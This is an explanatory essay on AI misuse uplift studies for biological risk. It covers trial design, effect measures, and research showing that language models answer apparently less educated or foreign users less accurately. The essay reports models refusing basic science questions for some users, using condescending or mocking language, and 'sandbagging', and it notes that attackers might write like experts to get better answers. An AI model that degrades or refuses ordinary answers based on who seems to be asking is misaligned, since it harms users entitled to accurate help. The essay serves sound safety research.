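# When AI models answer novices worse: what it means for studies of misuse uplift

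## What an uplift study measures

In an uplift study, people with and without access to an AI model attempt the same task, and researchers compare their results. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. Researchers have run these experiments on teaching, programming and political persuasion. Other uplift studies, mostly in biology, concern misuse. Participants attempt the kind of work an attacker would have to master, and researchers test whether a large language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) gets people with little training further than a search engine would.

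People with little training are a concern because there are so many of them. Few people know enough to make a biological weapon, and very few of those want to. If a model could supply the missing knowledge, many more people could try. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, links this case to more frequent attacks by non-state actors using known agents. A model reaches the framework's "High" threshold, and needs safeguards before release, if it gives anyone with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses similar wording, and its example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

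The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to evaluate each systemic risk they identify, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists human uplift studies among the methods. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with that code and a Californian law, and the framework repeats the novice threshold almost word for word.

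### Why benchmark scores stopped settling the question

Uplift studies are slow. For some time, developers could argue more quickly that a model did not know enough to be dangerous by showing that it scored below human experts on biology benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with answer keys). That argument failed in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) later tested AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools) on three tasks that combine biology and programming. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three.

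A developer can learn more from a low benchmark score than from a high one. If a model cannot answer an expert's question, it probably cannot coach a novice through the same problem, so failure is fairly good evidence of safety. Success shows only that the model can produce the knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that benchmarks don't test whether an untrained person can get that knowledge out of the model, tell the right parts from the wrong ones and act on them. Nor do they test the manual skill that laboratory work demands. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, benchmark scores could understate or overstate what a novice can do with a model. Most benchmarks put each question to a model once. A person can spend hours with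 several models, checking one against another, and may end up with better answers than the benchmark recorded, or with worse ones if they handle the exchange badly.

In February 2026, Anthropic described its position on biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. OpenAI likewise holds that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

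Trials with human participants measure what benchmarks miss, but their results arrive late. An organizer of a laboratory trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025 wrote for METR that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Anthropic likewise complains that stronger models are available by the time results come in from the laboratory work it has supported. Since a full trial for every release is not feasible, the organizer proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quick tests. That seems sensible for models a company can still restrict after release, but, as the organizer concedes, it does little for models whose release nobody can undo.

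### How a study runs

Researchers recruit participants and decide who counts as a novice, using definitions that differ between studies. They randomly assign each person to one of two groups, or arms. The treatment arm gets the model and the internet, while the control arm gets only the internet. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and graders score the results without knowing which arm produced them, which is called blind scoring. The researchers then compare the arms. They can attribute a difference in results to the model because, with enough people, random assignment spreads talent, motivation and prior knowledge about evenly across both arms.

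An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group worked with the internet alone, and half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The experts given GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one. Participants completed five written tasks in supervised sessions of up to five hours. An outside specialist scored the answers from 1 to 10 against a detailed rubric, without knowing whether the participant had access to GPT-4, and a second specialist confirmed the scores. Mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference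 was statistically significant.

An uplift study can isolate what a model adds only by comparing people who use it with a control arm. A chatbot may give an alarming answer that a short search would also have turned up, and OpenAI found more dangerous material online than its staff had expected.

But the comparison can understate how much a model helps. If people in the control arm secretly use a chatbot, both arms have a model and the gap between them shrinks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such trials, lists this contamination as a threat to a valid result. Even participants who follow the rules can see AI text, since search engines now place machine-written summaries above their results. Zhang and colleagues had their control participants switch to a view without the summaries. Today's internet is also probably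 a tougher comparison than the 2021 tools that OpenAI names in its threshold, so a model may look less helpful in a study than it would against the company's own baseline.

### Three ways to state a result

Suppose 5% of the control arm complete a task and 17% of the treatment arm do. The difference is 12 percentage points. The ratio of success rates, which many papers call the risk ratio, is 17 divided by 5, or 3.4.

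The odds ratio takes one more step. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are 5/95 (about 0.053) in the control arm and 17/83 (about 0.205) in the treatment arm. Dividing the second by the first gives about 3.9. When success is rare, the odds ratio stays close to the ratio of success rates. When success is common, the two come apart badly:

| Internet alone | With the model | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
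|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 points | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 62% | 12 points | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 85% | 60 points | 3.4 | 17 |

The difference in success rates is usually the most direct measure of danger, because multiplying it by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. A ratio can be large even when the absolute chance of success is tiny, but it is useful for applying a result to a group with a different starting rate, if there is reason to think the ratio holds there.

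Published studies vary in which of these measures they use. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gathers the human studies since 2023 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Its comparison includes ratios of 2.53 and 1.70 for two Claude models, a difference in mean scores tested across 15 red-team groups, and a laboratory study of eight people with no statistical test. Some of the ratios compare average marks rather than success rates. If a plan's mark rises from 2 out of 10 to 5, the ratio is 2.5, but the plan may still be certain to fail. One remedy is to pick a mark that would cause concern and count how many people reach it, as OpenAI did with 8 out of 10.

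Any such figure is an estimate from a limited number of people. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the study were repeated many times, 95% of the ranges would contain the true effect. Statistical power is the chance that a study with a given number of participants will detect a real effect of a given size.

With 100 people in each arm, 5 successes against 17 gives an interval of roughly 3 to 21 points for the difference and about 1.3 to 9 for the ratio. With 25 people in each arm, as in each half of OpenAI's study, the same rates would mean about one success against four, and a gap of three people can easily arise by chance. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, entirely above the ratio of 1 that would mean no effect. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the interval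 for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the model could have hindered people or more than doubled their success.

Researchers disagree about how strict the statistical test should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for a p-value below 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05, before anyone claims a new causal effect. (The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the model made no difference.) The example with 100 people per arm has a p-value of about 0.01, so it would pass the usual threshold and fail the stricter one. OpenAI argued that in a test meant to give warning, a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. For misuse studies, OpenAI's argument is stronger, because a small trial with a strict threshold will nearly always find "no significant uplift", whatever the model can do, and that phrase is easy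 to misread as "no uplift". *Principles and Guidelines* also calls for reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals, and a reader worried about misuse should look first at the upper end of the interval.

### Measured and real-world uplift

Organizations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, RAND, an American research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute describes uplift studies as assessing how bad actors might use a system to do real harm. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) quote a definition like RAND's: the effect of access to a model on human performance, relative to tools such as internet search.

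Measured uplift is the difference or ratio that a study reports for its own participants, models and conditions. Real-world uplift is the help a model would give to the people who would misuse it, allowing for any ways they adapt. Researchers cannot recruit those people, so they have to infer real-world uplift from measured uplift.

The measured figure may well be too low. As the METR post explains, a trial measures both what the model can do and how well the participants use it, and many participants may be slow to learn. OpenAI's volunteers had five hours, a limit an attacker would not face. OpenAI now treats any one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

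Other features of a study can raise the measured uplift. OpenAI trained its volunteers to use language models beforehand and gave its experts a model without refusals. Its written tasks also left out laboratory work, where many attempts would presumably fail. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot study, argues that researchers should base their definition of uplift on an explicit model of the risk. In practice, that requires them to say who the imagined attacker is and what that person would do with a chatbot before they choose what to measure.

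The choice of attacker matters because language models sometimes give a less accurate or less complete answer to the same question when the user seems uneducated or unskilled. In an uplift study, this answer degradation affects only the arm with model access, since a web page shows the same text to every reader. In the earlier example, suppose novices would reach 17% with the answers a specialist receives, but only 11% with the answers they actually get. With the control arm at 5%, the study reports an uplift of 6 points instead of 12. The lower figure could mean that weaker answers reduce the real risk, or only that the study underestimates it.

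It is plausible that the world is safer when models answer novices worse. The thresholds concern people with basic training, and their writing tends to show their level of training. A would-be attacker who gets a mediocre answer may not know that a better one was available. For that person, 6 points is the true figure, and a trial that recruits ordinary novices measures it correctly.

The study could just as plausibly underestimate uplift. A volunteer has little reason to hide inexperience or experiment with how a message sounds. Someone set on causing harm has weeks to try different approaches, and could try writing like an expert. If that works, the correct figure is 12 points, and a developer who relied on the study has underestimated the help by half. Whether the study's figure is too high or too low depends on whether models respond to how a message sounds or to what it asks for, and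 on how many people set on causing harm would discover that writing like an expert helps.

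## Evidence that models answer some users worse

A worse answer counts as answer degradation only if a change in who seems to be asking caused it. The question, the facts supplied and the thing asked for must all stay the same. Write A(q, u) for the chance that a model answers question q correctly when the user seems to be u. The size of the degradation is then

A(q, specialist) − A(q, novice)

with the same q in both terms. Novices may also ask vaguer questions and make poorer use of the replies, but those are separate problems. A study that lets the question change along with the user cannot tell them apart from degradation.

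Many experiments compare a model's answers to a described user with its answers when no user is described. That comparison can mislead, because some models do worse when any irrelevant text comes before a question. A gap between two described users is better evidence that a model answers some users worse.

### A simpler answer can be a better one

A chatbot that explains vaccines to a schoolchild in plain words, and gets the facts right, has simplified its answer without making it worse, and the child probably learns more. In an uplift study, a plain answer might likewise add a lot to what a novice can do, while a dense specialist answer that the novice cannot follow adds little. So evidence that models use shorter words with novices does not show that novices get less help, and may suggest that they get more.

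Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, argue for tailoring answers to the user's expertise because technical detail can overwhelm a novice. They built an agent that asks about the user's background before it answers. Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, tested how people receive tailored answers. Forty students of chemistry, computer science and business sent 1,270 queries to a chatbot and stated their expertise on each one. They then rated an ordinary answer and an answer written for their stated level. Mean satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 for the ordinary answers and 4.36 for the tailored ones. About half the queries came from people who called themselves novices on that point, so the result is largely about novices. However, the ratings measure satisfaction, and a novice would struggle to notice a missing step and may well prefer the answer that leaves it out.

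An answer can also be both simpler and worse, as when a model drops an important qualification to keep it short. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid the difficulty of telling simplification from degradation, because a wrong choice is not a simpler version of the right one. Most of the accuracy figures below come from exam-style questions, so they are easy to interpret but hard to apply to the long, open-ended exchanges of an uplift trial.

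### Telling the model who is asking

The idea that models answer some users worse dates from December 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They described the user as either very educated or very uneducated and asked questions from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark that tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Models endorsed more misconceptions for the user described as uneducated. Perez and colleagues called this sandbagging, a word researchers now use mostly for models that hide their abilities during testing. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, point out that the test covered only one question set and used models that were not publicly available. Perez and colleagues also reported no baseline score, so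 readers could not tell whether the "uneducated" label lowered accuracy or the "educated" label raised it.

In a study that appeared in its final form at the AAAI conference in 2026, researchers put short first-person biographies before the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The people described included a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate, a man from a small Texas town who had little schooling and repaired old cars, and a Russian villager who wrote in broken English. The models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all from early 2024. On TruthfulQA, all three scored significantly lower for the less educated users than they did with no biography. Claude also did so on SciQ, while GPT-4's losses there were too small to be significant.

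These biographies changed two things at once, because the less educated characters also wrote in dialect or made mistakes. To isolate schooling, Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote matched pairs in similar language, with the same hobbies and interests. The scores are percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
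|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

The largest drop in the table comes from one model and one combination of traits: Claude lost 25.5 points on SciQ when the biography described a less educated Iranian, compared with 2.4 points for a less educated American. GPT-4's scores barely changed. Llama 3 did worse on SciQ with every biography, but it did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, which looks more like distraction than a response to education.

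A further experiment used biographies of a man and a woman from each of three countries, the United States, Iran and China, and its results were more consistent. On SciQ, the less educated biographies lowered GPT-4's score by two to three points, Claude's by 3 to 16, and Llama 3's by 12 to 15. The educated biographies caused almost no drop for GPT-4 or Llama 3. However, the team had adapted the educated biographies from the web pages of real doctoral students and generated the others with GPT-4, so the two sets differed in more than education.

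Some of the lost accuracy comes from refusals, which count as failures because the score is the share of all questions that a model gets right. Claude declined to pick an answer 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users, against 3.61% with no biography and 3.01% for less educated Americans. GPT-4 almost never refused anyone. Some of the questions that Claude declined were basic school biology, such as when in the cycle ovulation occurs, and it answered them correctly for other users. The team also read the refusals by hand and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for educated users and for the other two models. In one refusal, Claude imitated a rustic accent and said that it had never heard of amniotic eggs. Because the 43.74% is a share of refusals, such language probably appeared in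 only a few percent of Claude's replies to these users.

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, ran a similar test on five question sets. They had models write one-line descriptions of users at three reading levels, from a young student to a specialist researcher, then added these descriptions before questions to three Claude models. Accuracy was lower for the lowest reading level than for the highest in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. Most of the gaps were small. Only three were statistically significant, and in all three, accuracy was lower for the lowest reading level. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 40.8% to 31.0% on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. The more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 53.8% to 48.5% on GPQA, a set of advanced questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but by only about one percentage point on PubMedQA.

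In the same study, describing the user as someone with no connection to the topic, such as an aspiring shipbroker, lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's score on PubMedQA from 40.2% to 18.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 53.2% to 44.1%. Nothing about a shipbroker suggests poor education, so part of what looks like an effect of users' low education may be an effect of their seeming unconnected to the topic.

### Letting the writing show it

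People seldom open a conversation with an autobiography. A model usually has to go by voice, meaning the vocabulary, grammar, tone and background details that suggest who wrote a message. In September 2026, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested the effect of written English at scale. They took requests that real users had typed in Chinese and had a language model translate each one into English at several levels of proficiency. Each translation had a target level from 1 to 4 on five features:

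- content, meaning relevance and the development of ideas
- organization
- vocabulary
- language use, which is mostly grammar
- mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation

This produced 190,911 prompt variants, all for writing tasks such as drafting an email or editing a text. Thirty-four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) answered the same sample of 5,000 variants. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, also graded all the answers from 1 to 5, using a clean translation of each request to establish what the user had meant.

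Disorganized prompts with a narrow vocabulary tended to get answers with the same faults, while misspellings and grammatical errors mostly did not carry over. Zhou and colleagues checked this on only three models.

Overall answer quality fell as well. Each extra point on a fluency scale was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality. Making a model ten times larger was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points, so the effect of one fluency point is modest but real. These estimates cover four of the features and exclude organization, which was too closely correlated with the others to separate. If the effects are linear and add up, a prompt at the bottom of all four scales would get an answer roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points worse than a prompt at the top, though few real prompts are at either extreme.

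Zhou and colleagues conclude that surface mistakes matter less than vocabulary and structure. That holds for the style of the answers, but less clearly for their quality, since mechanics and content had the largest effects on the overall grade. Misspelled requests tended to get worse replies, though the replies themselves were not misspelled.

It is harder to say how much of this is answer degradation. For the lowest level of content, the translator was told to make the ideas vague or off-topic, which changes the question itself. People who checked 100 of the translations rated them 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so a little information was lost. In pairs of requests with closely matched meanings, again tested on three models, better content, vocabulary and mechanics still went with better answers, but organization made almost no difference and better grammar went with slightly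 worse answers. The overall grade was a single judgment of helpfulness, detail, creativity and accuracy, and it correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.55). The study is good evidence that how people write affects the answers they get, but weaker evidence that poor writing gets them false information.

*MedRoundsQA* (2026) tests medical diagnosis by having simulated patients describe their symptoms to a model over several turns. It varies the patient's education, fluency, occupation and mood while keeping the clinical content the same. Every model diagnosed markedly better as the patient's education rose, and broken English lowered accuracy substantially. But the better-educated patients also gave more organized and medically precise histories, so the models may have received better information about the same illness.

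A user's stated identity and way of writing can affect a model's answers differently. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two small open-weight models to complete sentences taken from Wikipedia. In some conditions the user stated an identity in standard English, and in others the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English with no identity stated. Stating that the user was Black made the completions less similar to the original text, while the dialect instructions made them slightly more similar than standard English did. Similarity to Wikipedia is a crude measure of accuracy, and dialect is not a measure of education. Even so, the result suggests that experiments with stated biographies may not predict how models answer people who simply write as they normally do.

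### Possible causes

Researchers have suggested several explanations, which could all be partly right.

Language models first learn by predicting human text, in which confused questions probably get more confused answers than careful questions do. A model that imitates this pattern would give worse answers to people who write badly. *TruthfulQA* provided early evidence that models copy human error. The best model in 2021, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and its false answers often repeated popular misconceptions. Larger models did worse, as one would expect if better prediction also meant better imitation of mistakes. Claude's replies in the broken English of its supposed user also look like imitation, as does the mirroring that Zhou and colleagues found. But imitation alone would also reproduce the misspellings, so later training evidently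 suppresses some of what a model would otherwise copy.

That later training may also explain why models answer some users worse. Developers adjust models using human ratings of their answers, and raters who do not know a subject may prefer answers that match what they already believe. A model could then learn to offer misconceptions to people who seem likely to hold them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who take this idea from Perez and colleagues, report one result that fits it fairly well. GPT-4 and Llama 3 lost significant accuracy for less educated users only on the 437 TruthfulQA questions designed to exploit models' weaknesses in truthfulness. But imitation would also produce this result, and raters' preferences do not easily explain why Claude failed ordinary science questions on which few people hold a firm false belief. None of these studies trained the same model with and without human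 ratings, so the evidence for this cause is circumstantial.

Developers want answers to suit the reader, but this tailoring may also make some answers worse, because a model that adjusts its tone may change the facts it gives. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which adding an irrelevant description of the user changed whether a model's answer was right. In 868 of them, the model responded that it did not know something, often after answering the same question without the description. In 229, it withheld the answer because of what it inferred about the user's intent. Claude 3 Opus likewise told less educated users that it did not want to guess and possibly mislead them.

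A simple intervention supports the tailoring explanation. Akpinar and colleagues gave the models a brief instruction to act as objective question-answering assistants. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this reduced the relative change in accuracy caused by irrelevant descriptions from 22% to 0.3% on a set of short factual questions. The instruction contains no facts, so the model must already have had the answers. Claude 3 Sonnet improved much less, from an 89% change to 58%. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes a related problem, in which models with access to a user's history sometimes give answers that fit the history rather than the truth. Tailoring seems the best explanation for the refusals and the claims of ignorance, and imitation for the mirrored style.

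To tailor its answers, a model must form some estimate of who is writing. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for this estimate by training probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Llama 2 as it processed invented conversations. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had written both sides of these conversations, with users of different backgrounds. The best probes identified the user's level of education with about 96% accuracy. The team then pushed the internal activity towards "college" or "some schooling" while the model answered 30 questions, and GPT-4 matched every answer to the correct setting. Many of the changes may have been simplification, but setting the user to low socioeconomic status altered a fact in at least one answer. The model had offered both direct and connecting flights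 to Hawaii, and under that setting it stated that there were no direct flights.

A high probe score does not prove that a model represents its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) argues that such a score means little until someone compares it with what simpler information predicts. In its chemistry example, coarse properties of a molecule already accounted for most of the probe's raw score. Education shows in word choice, so a classifier given only the user's words might do nearly as well as a probe of the model's activity. Chen and colleagues partly address this concern by reporting that accuracy generally rose in the model's deeper layers. Their interventions are stronger evidence because they changed the model's answers.

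Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for perceived expertise directly in three small models. They averaged the internal activity h produced by statements of experience, and subtracted the average for statements of inexperience:

e = mean(h for experts) − mean(h for novices)

They then added a multiple of e to the activity while the model answered a question, replacing h with h + αe. A positive α raised the reading level of the answers and a negative α lowered it. In two of the three models, a user who claimed a college degree also scored higher along this direction than one who said they had never attended college. So perceived expertise can change how complex an answer is, at least in small models. Fuentes and Mueller did not measure whether the simpler answers were less accurate, so the causal evidence is much stronger for simplification than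 for degradation.

### How far the results reach

The contrasts in these experiments are mostly wider than the one that matters for uplift. A volunteer in a misuse trial is often a university student, and Anthropic's example of a basic background is a science or engineering degree. Neither resembles a villager with no schooling. Some other descriptions that Akpinar and colleagues tried come closer. These present the user as a high-school student with a science project, a graduate student or an established specialist, all interested in the subject of the question. The percentages correct on the two most relevant question sets were:

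| Test and model | High-school student | Graduate student | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.0 | 34.9 | 37.8 |
| GPQA, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 37.8 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| GPQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.7 | 54.7 | 51.3 |
| PubMedQA, Claude 3 Sonnet | 49.2 | 46.6 | 44.6 |
| PubMedQA, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 46.5 | 46.0 | 48.6 |
| PubMedQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.6 | 55.9 | 56.2 |

Claude 3 Sonnet did significantly better for the specialist on GPQA and for the high-school student on PubMedQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of the three models, showed no significant difference on either. The evidence that models give worse answers to users with less training is therefore weak when all the users sound interested and literate.

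A model can also learn less about a user from ordinary messages than from a biography. When Cao and Huang had GPT-4o guess a user's expertise five times from the same exam question, its guesses agreed poorly, with kappa scores of 0.41 and 0.31 on two question sets (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). However, an exam question contains little information about the person asking it. When Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 ten earlier queries from the same person, labelled with that person's stated expertise, it could place a new query on a five-level expertise scale from the text alone, with an average error of about half a level. In a trial that lasts days or weeks, a model that can still access the earlier conversation could gather much evidence about its user. Whether its answers would get worse as a result is unknown.

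These experiments used school science, trivia, diagnosis and office writing, and none used hazardous biology. Even for ordinary medical questions, *MIRA* (2026) calls it an open problem which features of a user's message change how deep and useful the answer is. A model can omit more in a long troubleshooting session than on a multiple-choice test, but the user also has more chances to ask again.

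The studies also tested models that are now generations behind current systems, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the Claude 3.5 models. The limited trend among these models is encouraging, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied less with the user than Claude 3 Sonnet did. Zhou and colleagues included several open-weight models from 2026, but none larger than 70 billion parameters.

No published experiment appears to have measured how a 2026 frontier model's accuracy changes when only the apparent user changes. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) changed both the apparent user and the information in the prompt. GPT-5.6-Terra passed 22 of 40 difficult reasoning tasks with prompts in the role of an expert, against 9 with the baseline prompts, but the expert prompts also explained how each problem was built and supplied a strategy for solving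 it. A proper test would cost little compared with other uplift research. It would put the same biology questions, with the same facts, to a current model in several voices, and graders who didn't know which voice was used would score the answers for accuracy and completeness.

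## Four reasons a novice gets less from a model, and how to tell them apart

A test like that would not show how much of a novice's low score in an uplift study comes from worse answers. Novices may also leave out facts the model needs, miss mistakes in its replies, fail to carry out good advice, or rarely use the model. These causes have different implications for the real danger, because a person who learned to write like an expert might get better answers but still would not know which facts to supply or which replies to distrust.

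### What each cause looks like

Suppose two people ask a model why their bread came out flat and heavy. Both give the same recipe, oven temperature and rising time, but one writes like a professional baker and the other like a beginner. If the model tells the baker that the dough needed longer to rise, but gives the beginner only encouragement and a tip about fresh yeast, the beginner has received a degraded answer.

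Suppose the beginner never mentions the rising time. The model has to guess it, as it would if the baker left it out. The beginner has asked a weaker question, and some of the clearest evidence on weaker questions comes from programming. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken a single programming course. Each student saw a few examples of what a short program should do and described the program in words, and a model wrote the code. When the task was to total a grocery bill, one student described the arithmetic correctly, but the program failed until the student added that the result should have two decimal places.

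Lucchetti and colleagues broke each task down into a handful of such facts. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained all of these facts and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. Students whose prompts failed often reworded them without adding anything. If a student's attempts led back to a failure the student had already seen, the chance of eventual success was 30%, compared with 72% otherwise. Of the 44 series of attempts that escaped such a loop, 33 escaped when the student added a fact or gave more detail about one.

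A novice may get a good answer to a good question and still not use it well. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it. Some participants had GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. But participants with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, which was worse than the control group.

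So in this study, more than half of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The cause of the earlier loss, roughly 26 points, is harder to determine. Some participants left out symptoms, and the models misread some messages, but the models might also have responded less well to ordinary people's writing than to the doctors' prose. The study has no comparison that would separate these causes.

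It is partly understandable that participants overlooked the right condition, because only 34.0% of the conditions the models suggested were correct. Of the conditions listed in the final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than the models at telling good suggestions from bad.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that users who lack knowledge of a field cannot judge whether a model's guidance is accurate. She sees a paradox for anyone who expects AI to replace expertise, since the people who most need the help are the least able to tell when it is bad. She adds that even error-free instructions do not supply practical skill or the judgment to adapt them to local conditions. Soviet weapons staff who received detailed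 protocols from another institute still needed its scientists to come and work beside them.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge (skill that is hard to put into words) may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who succeeded at complex chemical work to make an explosive.

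The paradox seems strongest where a mistake stays hidden until late in the work. It is weaker where failure is quick and obvious, as when a program fails its tests, because even a beginner knows something is wrong. It also weakens as models improve, since a person who cannot spot errors loses little when there are few. Some novices do cope with errors, and Bean and colleagues saw participants steer a conversation away from a model's mistake. I would treat the paradox as a good reason to expect novices to use answers less well, rather than as a fixed limit on what they can achieve.

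People can also reject correct advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied skilled trivia players who teamed up with AI systems in a live competition.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that teams that first proposed a wrong answer failed to adopt a correct one from their AI teammate 3.9% of the time.

The remaining reason is that a novice may use the model too little. They may not think to ask, or may give up after one unhelpful reply. Professionals can also make little use of a model. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians who used an AI model on clinical cases averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it. They scored below leading models alone, and they left many of the model's appropriate recommendations out of their own plans. If they had included every recommendation they received, they would have outscored the model. However, the number of messages did not predict how well a physician did, so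 brief use may not explain their lower scores.

The causes can also reinforce one another. A beginner who gets a vague first answer, whether because of voice or a missing fact, has less reason to ask a second question.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. An uplift study has 100 tasks, and each task needs one answer from a model.

| Outcome | Out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to experts' questions | 80 |
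| Correct answers to novices' questions, rewritten in an expert voice | 60 |
| Correct answers to novices' questions in their own voice | 54 |
| Tasks that novices complete with the model | 40 |
| Tasks that the control arm completes with the internet alone | 25 |

The reported uplift is 40 − 25 = 15 points. Novices get 20 fewer correct answers because their questions are weaker, and 6 fewer because of their voice. They also use the answers less well, so 54 correct answers lead to only 40 completed tasks.

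To estimate the uplift without degradation, suppose novices would use the extra correct answers at the same rate as before:

60 × (40 / 54) = 44.4 completed tasks

44.4 − 25 = 19.4 points of uplift

The study therefore understated the uplift by 4.4 points, a serious error for a developer close to a threshold. But the model gave experts correct answers on 80 tasks while the novices finished only 40, and voice explains only about a ninth of that gap.

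The figure of 19.4 holds only if novices still carry out 74% of the answers. If they carried out none of the six extra answers, the uplift would remain at 15 points, and if they carried out all six, it would be 21. The uplift could even fall, because answers written for an expert may be harder to follow. If novices carried out fewer than two thirds of them, they would complete fewer than 40 tasks despite getting better answers.

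The losses multiply, so the cost of each one depends on the others:

80 × 0.75 (questions) × 0.90 (voice) × 0.74 (use) ≈ 40

If the novices asked the questions experts ask and used every correct answer, the same 10% loss from voice would mean 8 fewer completed tasks instead of 4.4. A study that reports the share of the shortfall due to voice therefore needs to state what it assumes about the questions novices ask and how they use the answers.

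Every novice in the example asks the model about every task, so the example doesn't show the effect of using the model too little. If the novices asked about only a representative half of the tasks, and did as well as the control arm on the rest, they would complete 32.5 tasks. The measured uplift would drop to 7.5 points, even though the model's answers were as good as before.

### Changing one thing at a time

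To isolate the effect of degraded answers, researchers can log the novices' messages and rewrite each one in an expert voice without changing its content. They then give both versions to the same model and score the answers blind. In the example, this is the comparison between 54 and 60.

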